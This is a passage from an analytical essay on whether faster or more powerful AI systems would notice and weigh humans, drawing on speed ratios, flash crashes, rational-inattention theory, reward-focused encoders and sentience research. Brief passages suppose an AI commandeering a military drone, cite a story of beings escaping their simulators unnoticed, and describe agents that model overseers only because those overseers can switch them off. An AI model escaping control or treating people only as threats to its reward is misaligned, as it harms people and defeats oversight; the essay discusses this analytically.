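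Dividing a billion by a hundred is also misleading, because one tick of a chip is not one thought. An AI model performs an enormous number of operations to produce a single word.

A second group of objections was that the physical world does not speed up along with the mind. Suppose an AI takes over a military drone and wants it to fly 100 times faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the drone needs 10,000 times the energy, and it has to deliver that energy in a hundredth of the time, which means a million times the power. No existing drone could do it. Chemical reactions, deliveries and experiments would not speed up either, nor would the people whose help the AI might need. Critch's defenders replied that an AI could talk to thousands of people at once, and that companies that cut slow humans out of their decisions would beat those that did not. Both replies are reasonable,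 but the advantage they describe is much smaller than doing everything 10 million times faster.

The two ratios give very different pictures of what it would be like to deal with us:

| What happens | How long it takes us | At 100 times | At 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tick of the clock | 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 116 days |
| A spoken sentence | 5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 1.6 years |
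| A night's sleep | 8 hours | 33 days | about 9,100 years |

A mind in the third column would find people tedious, because talking to them would be like exchanging letters. But humans exchanged letters for centuries and still recognized each other as thinking beings.

Language models already write at speeds in that range. In 2025, commercial services commonly produced around 100 tokens a second, and the fastest specialised chips passed 2,000. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, and people speak about two and a half words a second, so the models wrote roughly 30 to 600 times faster than people talk. Models read even faster than they write, because they can process all the words of a document in parallel. At 5,000 tokens a second, a model reads roughly a thousand times faster than a person.

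AI agents lose much of this speed advantage when they act. A web page that takes two seconds to load takes two seconds for the agent too. Agents may even notice changes more slowly than people do. An agent that operates a computer by looking at a screenshot after each action sees nothing between screenshots, so it can miss a briefly displayed warning that a person would have read.

### Why the slow side sees less

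A fast observer can follow a slow subject by recording it and speeding up the playback, as time-lapse film does for plants. If a camera takes one frame every ten minutes and a projector shows 24 frames a second, a shoot appears to grow 14,400 times faster than it did. A mind running 10 million times faster than ours could do the same with a human voice. Clear speech needs about 16,000 measurements a second, so the mind would take one roughly every ten minutes of its own time. After 116 days it would have a full second of speech, which it could play back in one second of its own time.

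Anders Sandberg (2018) explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* why the world is dim and noisy to a very fast sensor. If light of intensity *I* falls on a sensor that takes *f* samples a second, each sample gets only *I*/*f* of energy. But the observer can add samples together. The sum of *N* samples contains *N* times the signal, while random noise grows only by a factor of √*N*, so an observer willing to wait can recover most of the picture.

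The slow observer has no equivalent trick. If it takes a sample every *T* seconds, anything that begins and ends within *T* leaves at most one blurred impression. People can see a camera flash that lasts a thousandth of a second because it is bright, but they cannot tell one flash from ten packed into the same hundredth of a second. Boström and colleagues illustrate the loss by plotting the paths of two blowflies chasing each other. One plot uses 40 points a second, about the human eye's rate in that light, and the other uses 120, the flycatcher's rate. The second plot shows turns that are missing from the first. The researchers could draw it only because a high-speed camera had been running. A slow observer can use a faster instrument in this way, but it has to set it up before the event.

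A slow being therefore has far more trouble noticing a fast one than the fast one has noticing it. This gives the faster, stronger side the better view, unlike in Voltaire's story, where the humans saw better despite being weaker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is told from the viewpoint of the faster beings. Humanity lives inside a simulation run by much slower beings, whose first picture arrives as a pattern of flickering stars, one bit a second for about a month and a half. The next comes ten years later. People store the frames, study them for millennia, and work out that the senders are patiently trying to teach them the word for "rock". Humans eventually break out into the senders' world, which takes half a billion years for them and three days for the senders, who never suspect anything. The story assumes its ratio of speeds, so it is no evidence that such a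 gap could arise, but it is right about which side would fail to notice the other. The slow beings built the simulation and knew that it was running, but they missed everything that happened between one of their moments and the next.

So speed wouldn't prevent a fast AI from seeing humans, and if it overlooked them, it would be failing to look. But protests from the slower side arrive late. Gulliver's scream saved him because the reaper lived at the same speed and could stop in mid-stride. An agent working 100 times faster would do more than a minute and a half of work, by its own clock, during a one-second scream.

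### Market crashes that nobody could watch

Something like this experiment has taken place in stock markets. Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes that lasted less than a second and a half. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times in a row and lose at least 0.8 per cent. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or more than ten per trading day. (*Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) gives the rate as almost one a day, which must be a mistake.) Crashes became much more frequent below about 650 milliseconds, and spikes below about 950. Johnson and colleagues concluded that trading at those speeds had changed from a mixture of humans and machines to machines alone.

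These crashes happened too fast for any trader to see them and step in. The researchers found them afterwards in price data that recorded every change to the millisecond. An investor whose shares sold at the bottom would also have learned of it from a record. The programs involved were much simpler than anything Critch has in mind. They responded to prices and orders and could not detect the people who owned the money.

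The explanation for these events has held up less well than the count of them. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single market order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of such events. One big order can move the price that much without any runaway reaction between algorithms. Fewer than 40 per cent of the prices recovered completely within the next hundred trades, although a quarter had almost recovered after a single trade. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extends the comparison to 2014 and 2021, when machines did almost all the trading, and notes that the time scales still leave people very little chance to intervene.

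Even a full record may not explain an event. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reports that when US government bond prices swung sharply on 15 October 2014, officials went through the data participant by participant and found no "clear, single cause". Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for the difference between the speed of a process and the speed of those meant to control it, and expects the gap to keep widening as computing gets faster.

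### Small and fast, large and slow

The economist Robin Hanson links speed to size in *The Age of Em* (2016), a study of a future society of "ems", or computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems can run at many speeds, and Hanson takes about a thousand times human speed as typical. A fast em that wants a physical body needs a small one, because long limbs respond too slowly to feel natural. At a thousand times human speed, its body would be a thousandth of our height, or 1.7 millimetres.

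Such an em would be much safer underfoot than Gulliver was. Its legs are a thousand times shorter than ours but move a thousand times faster, so it walks as fast as we do. If a human foot took half a second to come down, the em would have more than eight minutes, by its own clock, to see the foot and walk some 70 centimetres out of the way, probably without the human ever knowing that anyone had been there.

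Very large minds have the reverse difficulty. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system needs for one basic step:

*S* = length / (signal speed × step time)

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and a step takes about a thousandth of a second, so *S* is about 1. If *S* is much larger, the parts spend most of their time waiting for signals from each other. A human-like mind that acts as a whole within a tenth of a second could be at most 30,000 kilometres across, even with signals travelling at the speed of light. The limit shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up, to 300 kilometres at 100 times human speed and 3 metres at 10 million times. A mind as fast as the ones Critch describes would have to fit into a room, so it could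 not think as a single unit across data centres on several continents.

Micromegas would be far slower if his signals travelled along nerves than if they travelled at the speed of light. A signal would take 24 seconds to cross his brain, which would be about 2.4 kilometres wide, and six minutes to get from his foot to his head. At the pace Voltaire gives him, he would walk another 110 kilometres before he could feel what he had stepped on.

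A large mind can get round some of this by working in layers. Sandberg points out that human brains already do this. Quick lower-level systems handle much of our perception and movement, and the conscious mind regards as its own actions that began several hundred milliseconds before it was aware of them. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he calculates that a planet-sized computer could synchronise all its parts at only about 25 cycles a second, but could contain much faster parts that coordinate with each other more slowly. The outside world might seem to move at a convenient speed to the whole system but seem frozen to its individual parts. One of those parts could injure a person before the rest of the system had registered that anyone was there.

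## Limited attention and what it leaves out

An agent whose senses are sharp and quick enough to detect a smaller party may still keep no information about it. The agent has limited capacity to take in information, so it has to choose what to know. The economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory of that choice in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). He assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. An agent in this theory decides beforehand what to learn about, and how precisely, based on how much its mistakes about each thing would harm it.

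### Low stakes and complete blindness

Suppose a farm manager has to decide each morning where to send the harvesting machines. The price of grain, the moisture of the crop and the number of mice nesting in it all change from day to day. For each, let σ² be the variance, which measures how unpredictably it changes, and let *w* be what a given error about it costs the manager. The product, *v* = *w*σ², is the importance-weighted variance. Say it is 100 for the price, 25 for the moisture and 1 for the mice. The number of mice may change a great deal, but its *w* is tiny because the manager can lose only a little grain to them. The calculation leaves out the harm the harvest does to the mice.

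If a quantity follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), each bit of information about it can cut the remaining error to a quarter. The first bit about the price therefore removes 75 units of expected loss, while the first bit about the mice would remove only 0.75. The manager does best by always giving the next small amount of capacity to whichever quantity has the largest remaining error. The price gets all the capacity until its error falls to 25, the same as the moisture's, and then the two share it equally. The mice get none until both of those errors have fallen to 1.

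Information theorists call this solution reverse water-filling, and *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) restates the general rule. For independent Gaussian quantities there is a level *L* such that each quantity gets

½ log₂(*v*/*L*) bits if *v* is greater than *L*, and no bits otherwise.

The agent's total capacity fixes *L*, because the bits have to add up to what the agent has. Every quantity that gets any bits ends up with the same remaining error, *L*. For the farm manager the rule gives these results:

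| Total capacity | *L* | Bits for the price | Bits for the moisture | Bits for the mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.6 bits | 4 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 5.6 bits | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 8.6 bits | 0.25 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1 |

*L* is an attention threshold, the level of importance below which an agent of limited capacity keeps no information about a thing. A manager with 3.6 bits and a faint interest in mice has no idea how many are in the field. Even a vague estimate would rise and fall a little with the true number, but this manager guesses the long-run average every morning, whether there are no mice or hundreds. The manager may know perfectly well that fields contain mice, but has no information about the mice in this field today, which are the ones the machines will kill.

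In another version of the theory, the agent has no fixed capacity and buys as much information as it likes at a price λ. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, give the resulting amount of attention, ξ, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In the notation used here, their formula is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/2*v*),

so attention is exactly zero whenever *v* is no greater than λ/2.

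The review's main example of a yes-or-no choice is an employer deciding whether to accept a job applicant. Studying the application takes attention, so the employer does better to read it carefully when unsure about the applicant, but to decide without reading it when already holding a firm opinion, perhaps because of the applicant's group. In the case that Maćkowiak and colleagues plot, the employer decides without reading once about 90 per cent sure either way. The employer then rejects a good applicant from a group with a bad reputation without looking at the available evidence, and never learns of the mistake.

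### How far the theory can be trusted

The sharp cutoff does not depend on one particular way of measuring how much attention information requires. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) derives exact cutoffs from a different family of measures. But the cutoff can vanish if the record must also serve another purpose. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness* (2026) analyses compression whose output must also look statistically realistic. Components below a cutoff again get no bits, but the cutoff falls towards zero as the sender and receiver share more random numbers. A farm manager who only has to make good decisions does not need to keep a realistic picture of the field.

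A more serious doubt is whether real agents choose what to notice as freely as the theory supposes. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, though under the standard cost formula the place should make no difference. They think the theory fits best when someone repeatedly makes the same kind of decision with plenty of information available. It fits badly when a car ahead bursts a tyre and spins, because nobody has time to work out what is worth looking at.

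Gulliver's scream in the cornfield was an interruption of this kind. The reaper heard him without having decided to listen for small people. A machine that takes in only the readings its designers selected can't be interrupted like that. The theory should therefore apply best to routine work by such machines, where a small party has the least chance of being noticed.

The theory also changes the order of the four steps. In the cornfield, detection came first and weight much later. For an agent that budgets its attention, weight comes first, because *w* helps determine whether the agent looks at all. The manager who runs over a nest this morning does so unwittingly, but doesn't know the nest is there because of indifference to mice. If *w* were more than four times as large, the mice would cross the threshold at 3.6 bits and the manager would start to count them.

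Raising *w* isn't always enough, because *v* also depends on σ². Someone who cares a lot about mice but feels certain that this field has none will see no point in checking. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that an agent with mistaken prior beliefs also pays attention to the wrong things, which can make the mistakes more damaging. Voltaire's Saturnian, who was sure that nobody sensible would live on Earth, had little reason to keep searching it.

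### What greater capacity changes

More capacity lowers the threshold. The farm manager begins to track the mice at just above 5.6 bits. At 8.6 bits, the manager gives them a whole bit, which removes three-quarters of the error. If an advanced AI system relates to people as the manager relates to the mice, it should notice more about them as its capacity grows. This counts against the idea that a mind must stop noticing people as it becomes more powerful.

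However, powerful agents also tend to take on more. A manager with ten times the capacity, 36 bits, could spend more than 10 bits on the mice of a single farm. But if the manager runs ten such farms, each farm gets 3.6 bits, *L* is 4 again, and the manager knows nothing about the mice on any of them. A manager's workload can also grow faster than their capacity. Suppose the manager with 8.6 bits takes on two more crops, each with a price as important as the first. *L* rises from 0.25 to about 3.5, and the mice lose their one bit even though they are as important as before.

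This crowding out happens only if capacity is fixed. An agent that can keep adding capacity, with each unit as easy to add as the last, judges each thing separately, so new tasks do not push out old ones. Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate the difference with investors who follow two markets. When one market gets into trouble, investors with fixed capacity shift attention to it from the healthy market, and the trouble can spread. If they could keep adding capacity like that first agent, the two markets would stay independent. AI systems are somewhere in between. A company can rent more computing power to watch for bystanders, but at any given moment it has only so many chips, and it could use them for something that makes money.

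An agent may also track a total without tracking the individuals who make it up. Fulton (2022), in *Choosing what to pay attention to*, considers a monopolist that sells in two separate markets and does not know the demand in either. When information is cheap, the firm learns both the best average price and the difference in demand between the markets. When information becomes expensive enough, the firm stops collecting any about the difference and charges the same price in both markets, although it may still follow their average closely. A manager who economized on information in this way could know how well a town was doing overall without knowing that one street was suffering.

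### Agents that learn only what affects reward

Researchers in machine learning have deliberately built agents that discard information. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, a number its designers calculate from what happens. If the agent learns from camera images and its designers train it to reproduce each one, it uses capacity on irrelevant details such as clouds and the fronts of buildings.

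Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, avoided this with a method they named Deep Bisimulation for Control. Bisimulation is a strict test of whether two situations are the same for an agent's purposes. They are the same if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to situations that are again the same in this sense. Since exact matches are rare, the method uses a distance between situations. It trains the agent as follows:

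1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each image into a short list of numbers.
2. The agent acts on that list, and the program stores the image, the action, the reward and the next image.
3. The program draws stored situations at random and pairs them up.
4. For each pair it adds the difference in reward to a discounted estimate of how far apart the next situations are likely to be.
5. It adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the two lists comes closer to this sum.

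Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to represent two images almost identically if they lead to the same rewards, even if the images look entirely different. When they put unrelated video behind a simulated walking robot, the agent learned to ignore it and did much better than agents that had learned to reconstruct the whole picture. In a driving simulator, it covered an average of 179 metres of highway, compared with 123 for the best alternative.

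The driving agent also learned to treat a dark wall, a bright car and a truck on its right-hand side alike. Each was an obstacle, and Zhang and colleagues consider their differences irrelevant to the task. In terms of the four steps, the agent achieved detection but dropped the information it would have needed for recognition. Its reward did not depend on whether an obstacle, such as a car, had a driver inside.

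That reward was the number of metres travelled, minus a penalty for steering and 0.0001 for every newton-second of impact. Zhang and colleagues used it only to compare ways of encoding images, not as a rule for real roads. But suppose someone added pedestrians to the simulator and left the reward unchanged. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 10 metres a second delivers an impact of about 700 newton-seconds. The penalty would be 0.07, which the agent could offset by driving seven centimetres. Hitting a wall at the same speed and stopping would subtract 1.5 and leave the agent stuck. The agent would therefore have a reason to tell people from walls, but only because hitting a person would reduce its reward less.

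Information the encoder drops is also unavailable for later use. Zhang and colleagues prove that their representation still works for a new reward if it depends only on things that mattered to the old one. A robot that has learned to walk can use the same encoder to learn to run, but not to learn to pick up objects, because objects made no difference to walking and the encoder ignores them. An engineer who added a penalty for side effects (changes to the world that the task did not call for) to protect those objects would also have to retrain the encoder.

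### Models that may be wrong about everything else

Some agents plan ahead with a model, a set of predictions about what each action will lead to. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much such a model has to get right. Planning programs commonly estimate how good a situation *s* is by repeating one step:

new estimate for *s* = average of (*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)),

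where *r* is the next reward, *s′* the next situation, *V* the current estimate of how good each situation is, and γ a discount slightly below 1. Two models are value equivalent if this step gives the same answer with both, for every *V* and every way of acting that the agent will use. The agent's planning can't tell them apart, so it loses nothing by using the simpler one. Grimm and colleagues argue, much as Sims does about people, that an agent of limited capacity should spend it on what its decisions need. In their experiments on small tasks, such as catching a falling object, models built on this principle beat models trained to predict every change, especially when the models had to be small.

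In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues divide the state of the world into a part *x* that affects how much reward the agent can expect and a part *y* that never does. They show that a model can assign any behaviour to *y* and still lead to the best possible plan. If a person belongs to *y*, the agent's model can leave that person out or get their behaviour entirely wrong, and the agent will never fail at its task because of the error.

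The condition on *y* is strict, though. A person who can switch the agent off, block its way or complain to its owner affects its reward, so the agent needs to predict them. Such a model would leave out only people who had no power over the agent's success, and it would include the others only in the respects that mattered to the agent. The farmer in Brobdingnag, for example, saw that Gulliver was wasting away and thought only of how much money he could still make from him.

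An agent with more to do also has to model more of its world correctly. Grimm and colleagues show that each added way of acting, and each added function the model must handle, can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it, until only the perfect model is left. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a complete model of how actions lead from one state to another has 360 free numbers. By their formula, if the model has to give the right answers for all 4 actions and 5 independent functions, up to 200 of those numbers can still take any value. With 10 independent functions, all 360 are fixed.

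These papers cover simple agents and narrow tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a result for broader ones. Any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, including goals that take many steps, must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and someone who studies its choices can extract that model. The wider its goals or the better its performance, the more accurate the model has to be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random. The error in the extracted model shrinks with the square root of the planning depth, so quadrupling the depth halves the error.

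These theorems are good evidence that a highly capable general agent would keep track of more than one number. But the agent has to model only the things that some of its goals depend on. A system that could handle any request about a field would have to model the mice in it, because some requests would be about mice, but a system that only ever had to harvest the field would not, however well it did so.

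### What current agents keep and drop

Bisimulation is still in use. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies it to suppress visual features irrelevant to the task. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) measured what gets lost, using artificial worlds in which four hidden quantities shaped each image, alongside a more conspicuous distraction. A simple calculation could recover about 85 per cent of the variation in the four quantities from the image itself. After the agent was trained to predict one number, the value of each situation, only 10 per cent could be recovered from its internal state, compared with 76.5 per cent when the training target covered all four quantities. Vakalis also increased the number of independent predictions from one to four, and the agent's internal state captured exactly one more quantity with each addition.

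Another of Vakalis's experiments comes close to showing an attention threshold in a trained network. The network learned to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do at the start of their training. Tracking one hidden property of the sequence would have improved its predictions by about 0.3 per cent. The network had the data and was large enough to represent the property, but none of the internal states that Vakalis tested contained it. When Vakalis also trained the network to predict the property, it learned to do so. Vakalis calls this analysis exploratory, and it concerns one artificial environment. If the result holds elsewhere, designers can explicitly train a system to keep track of something that barely affects its performance on its main task.

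Most AI agents today use a large language model, and many simply feed it the whole history of the task at every step. Such an agent throws nothing away deliberately, but the history grows until it is expensive to process or no longer fits. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced it with a short summary that a small program updates after each action. A search procedure generated many such programs and looked for the one that maximised

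success at the task − λ × length of the model's input,

provided that success stayed close to its original level. This is Sims's trade-off in almost the same form, with the length of the input as the cost of attention. On simulated household chores the best programs cut the input by up to 71 per cent, and on simulated science experiments by up to 57 per cent. Success did not measurably change.

The saving is useful, and nothing in the study suggests that the agents harmed anyone. But the search scored each program only on success and length. Imagine that an agent looking for a mug opens a cupboard and the simulator reports a sleeping cat inside. A program that includes the cat in the language model's input makes that input longer without helping the agent find the mug sooner, so the search favours a program that leaves the cat out. The language model would have been able to infer that the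 cat should not be shut in, but it might never receive the information that the cat was there.

The comparison with the farm manager is inexact, because a language model has read an enormous amount about people before its first task. Representing what a character in a novel or the writer of an email knows and wants helps it predict what they will say next, so it starts with detailed knowledge of people that a reward for driving or harvesting would not have taught it. This knowledge has gaps, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) rates current agents' models of their users and of other agents as "implicit and partial". Even so, when such a system fails to recognize someone, it is more likely to lack a record of the particular person its next action will affect than to lack any idea of what a person is.

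### The forest as a quantity of timber

Institutions also keep selective records, whether clerks or AI systems run them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how governments try to make societies "legible". An official in the capital can't know every village and its customs, so the state makes maps, registers and standard measures that reduce local life to a few things it can count, mostly for taxes and conscription.

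Scott's opening example is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed in the late eighteenth century. The treasury wanted to know how much timber a forest could yield each year. Foresters sent assistants through sample plots with trays of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. The assistants hammered the matching nail into every trunk. The foresters then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were, and calculated the volume of wood. The method was fast and accurate, but it recorded only the wood. Villagers also grazed animals in the forest, cut branches for bedding, and gathered food and medicinal plants. The accounts omitted these uses, as well as the birds, insects and fungi.

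The farm manager's ignorance doesn't affect the mice until the machines arrive, but the foresters went on to remake the land to match their records, removing what the records had left out. They replanted it with Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows and cleared the undergrowth. The villagers lost their grazing and medicines at once. The first spruce trees grew very well, partly because they were living off the rich soil left by the old forest. Only in later generations of trees did production fall, by 20 to 30 per cent according to an estimate Scott quotes. Foresters put up nesting boxes to replace hollow trees and brought in colonies of ants, which schoolchildren looked after. The ants had been important to the timber all along, but because the trees take about eighty years to mature, nobody could have learned this quickly from the accounts.

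So a threshold can be wrong even by the agent's own standards. In Sims's theory, the agent knows what each thing is worth to it and ignores only what is worth little. But the foresters did not know what the undergrowth was worth to them, and they could not have learned it from their method of counting.

Being on the record can also be dangerous. Scott reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistical office made in 1941, under German occupation, with each dot standing for ten Jews. The city's careful population records helped the occupiers find the people they meant to deport, who would have been safer if the city had never counted them.

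In *Smelling Like a Market* (2001), the anthropologist Fernando Coronil objected that Scott's focus on the state obscures how markets simplify the world in much the same way. Scott had partly conceded the point in the introduction to his own book, which says that large-scale capitalism standardises things too, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". But the forest example supports Coronil more than this concession allows. The Prussian treasury counted timber because timber brought in money, and a private owner with the same customers would have had the same reason to count it and ignore the medicinal plants. Scott's remedy is to limit the power of central planners and respect the practical knowledge of local people. That might have saved the villagers' grazing, but only if the local people were not selling timber to the same merchants.

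## Recognising a mind and giving its interests weight

A larger party that has detected a smaller one still has to recognise that it has a mind. People usually do this quickly, from faces, voices and ways of moving, and they make mistakes when a creature lacks these familiar signs.

### Minds that move at our pace

Speed is one of those signs. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, asked 240 people to rate how fast various animals, plants and rocks move and how far each appears to have a mind, marking each rating on a 115-millimetre line. Humans averaged 108 for mind, a Venus flytrap 32, a sunflower 11 and a rock 6. The more something's speed differed from a human's, whether faster or slower, the less mind people attributed to it. An animal's brain weight did not predict its mind score.

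People already have opinions about sloths and hummingbirds, so the researchers showed 63 students films of less familiar things: robots, plastic figures and moving shapes. Each film had a version at roughly the pace of human walking, one at less than half that speed, and one at least two and a half times as fast. Students attributed the most consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence to whatever moved at the human pace. Another 49 students watched people walk down a city street, and attributed more mind to those walking at a normal 1.35 metres a second than to those walking at half or one and a half times that speed.

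The last experiment had the best controls. In a cartoon, a purple blob oozed along a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob was identical in every version, but the people in the background moved at its pace, at a third of that pace or at 3.3 times that pace. The 94 students who took part attributed the most mind to the blob when the people moved at its pace. The effect was small, with speed accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in their answers, and it only just reached statistical significance.

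Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people infer what a creature is thinking or wants when doing so is useful. Guessing what a very fast creature wants won't help anyone dodge it, and people can avoid a very slow one without guessing.

Later studies have given the idea less support. Zhuzha (2011), in *Attributing Mind to Others*, an undergraduate thesis, found no such effect when the walkers kept within the normal range of human speeds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed the original street films to 96 students and asked about a wider range of traits. Walkers at normal speed again scored higher on good traits such as helpfulness and compassion, but they scored lower on bad ones such as scheming and irritability. Scheming also requires a mind, so the students apparently liked the normal-speed walkers better without attributing more mind to them. Both follow-ups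 used only human walkers, so the original experiments are still the main evidence for nonhuman targets such as robots and blobs.

A simulation shows how a larger difference in speed could prevent recognition altogether. In *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions*, Severino, Winkler and Barwich (2025) placed two simple agents on a ring, each with three artificial neurons and one sensor that registered only whether something was close. An agent could run into its partner, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copied the partner's movements but never reacted to anything. The sensor gave the same signal for all three. The agents that evolved to find each other relied on reactions, because only a partner responds when touched. The researchers then sped up or slowed down one of the two agents. On average, the agents coped with differences of up to about tenfold. Beyond that, the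 faster agent treated its partner as the fixed object, and the slower one treated its partner as the shadow.

This resembles Critch's picture of fast AI systems to which people look like plants or rocks. But the simulated agents could rely only on an immediate reaction. A mind that could replay a recording at a different speed, or had read about people, would have other ways to tell a person from a rock.

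### Evidence of feeling in small animals

An ant cannot bow, kneel or offer a purse of gold, as Gulliver could, so biologists look for indirect signs of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Birch and several colleagues drew up eight criteria for the British government in 2021. Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell (2025) note in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that four concern the nervous system and four concern behaviour. The first four are whether the animal has nerve cells that respond to damage, whether it has brain regions that combine information from several senses, whether the two are connected, and whether painkillers or anaesthetics change its responses. The other four are whether it weighs avoiding harm against getting something it wants, tends its wounds, learns about dangers flexibly, and seeks out painkillers when injured.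 An animal that meets more of the criteria is a stronger candidate for sentience, but meeting all eight would not prove it.

Biologists need a list like this because an animal can react to damage without feeling anything. A person's hand jerks away from a hot stove before the pain arrives. A change that lasts for days is harder to explain as a reflex. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) looked for such a change in the black garden ant. They anaesthetised the ants, then removed the foot of one middle leg from some, burned that foot on others, and only handled the rest. They later put the ants on a plate that slowly warmed up.

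Four days after the injury, ants that had lost a foot began to walk faster at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so at 38 °C, a temperature that healthy ants avoid when they have a choice. In people, pain from something that used to be harmless is a common sign of nerve damage. The results for burned ants were mixed. They reacted later than uninjured ants when measured by walking speed, but earlier when measured by the share of time they spent moving. Vorjans and colleagues consider the findings consistent with chronic, pain-like processing and do not claim to have proved that ants feel pain.

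Other experiments test for something like moods. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) describe bumblebees that had learned to expect sugar water at a blue target but not at a green one. Bees given an unexpected drop of sugar beforehand flew more readily to a turquoise target, as if they had become more optimistic. Bumblebees also roll small balls about for no reward, and young bees do it most. As a caution, Chittka and colleagues note that after inescapable shocks, many animals stop trying to get away even once they could. This looks like despair, but researchers have produced the same state in headless cockroaches. *Honeybee Sentience*, a 2025 review, likewise treats a bee's grooming of its wounds as a protective reflex and not as conclusive evidence of felt pain.

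### Acting before the answer is in

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) proposes a way to make decisions while scientists still disagree about sentience. It opens with Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when brain inflammation left her unresponsive for around five months. Staff fed her through a tube and cleared her airway by suction without explaining what they were doing, because they presumed she was unconscious. When she could type again, she reported that the suction had hurt and frightened her and that she had wondered why she did not eat. Her carers were the same size and species as she was, and she was right in front of them, but they did not realise she was conscious because she could not signal it.

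Birch (2025) argues in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that instead of asking "Is it sentient?", people should ask whether something is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if scientists know enough to identify risks and design precautions. A system is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard but further research might change that, and if human activity affects the system. Birch counts adult insects as candidates, and insect larvae, spiders, snails and nematode worms as priorities. Birch considers it reckless or negligent to put a candidate at risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Ordinary citizens, informed by experts, would decide what is proportionate. *Dimensional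 welfare beyond pain* objects that the criteria for candidates are mostly about pain, and argues that legal protection should also cover the rest of an animal's welfare.

The scheme's weak point is the word "irresponsible". Somebody who cares nothing for insects will not think it irresponsible to ignore them, so the definition assumes some of the concern that recognition should lead to. Birch also worries that signs of sentience are too easy to produce, since an AI system may display them because it, or its designer, has learned that people look for them. The king of Brobdingnag had the same suspicion about Gulliver's talk.

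### Minds larger than ours

People may also fail to recognise minds much larger than their own. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialism is the view that everything that exists, including the mind, is physical. Schwitzgebel begins by imagining two alien species. One has a brain spread through limbs that can detach and move apart while communicating by light signals. The other looks like a woolly mammoth but has millions of tiny insects in its head where we have neurons. Both species talk, plan and look after their friends. A materialist who accepts that they are conscious can't insist that a mind must be in one place or made of nerve cells.

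The United States is also a physical thing with scattered parts, and its people exchange an enormous amount of information. As a whole, it defends its borders, counts its population, bargains with other countries and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel thinks that a materialist who grants consciousness to rabbits has no good reason to refuse it to a country. He does not insist that the country is conscious, and readers who find the idea absurd can take the argument as a reason to doubt materialism.

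One objection to the idea that a country could be conscious is that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that where systems overlap, only the one that integrates information most is conscious. People presumably integrate more than countries do, so the country would not be conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that, under such a rule, everybody would lose consciousness the moment their society became slightly better integrated than they were, even if nothing inside their heads had changed. Another objection is that the decisions of individual Americans explain everything the country does. But the activity of neurons may explain everything a person does, and nobody concludes from this that people have no minds.

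The biologist Michael Levin compares agents by how far their goals reach in space and time, which he calls their cognitive light cone. A bacterium responds to nearby sugar and to what it met in the last few minutes. A dog cares about its own neighbourhood but not about what will happen in the next town next month. A person can pursue goals on the other side of the world or beyond their own lifetime. Larger agents can also be made of smaller ones. A cell regulates its own chemistry, while cells that exchange electrical signals build and repair organs together, which no single cell could do. In Levin's account of cancer, a cell that loses these connections returns to cell-sized goals and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. Tumour cells cannot detect the person they are killing, so here small agents unwittingly harm a larger one.

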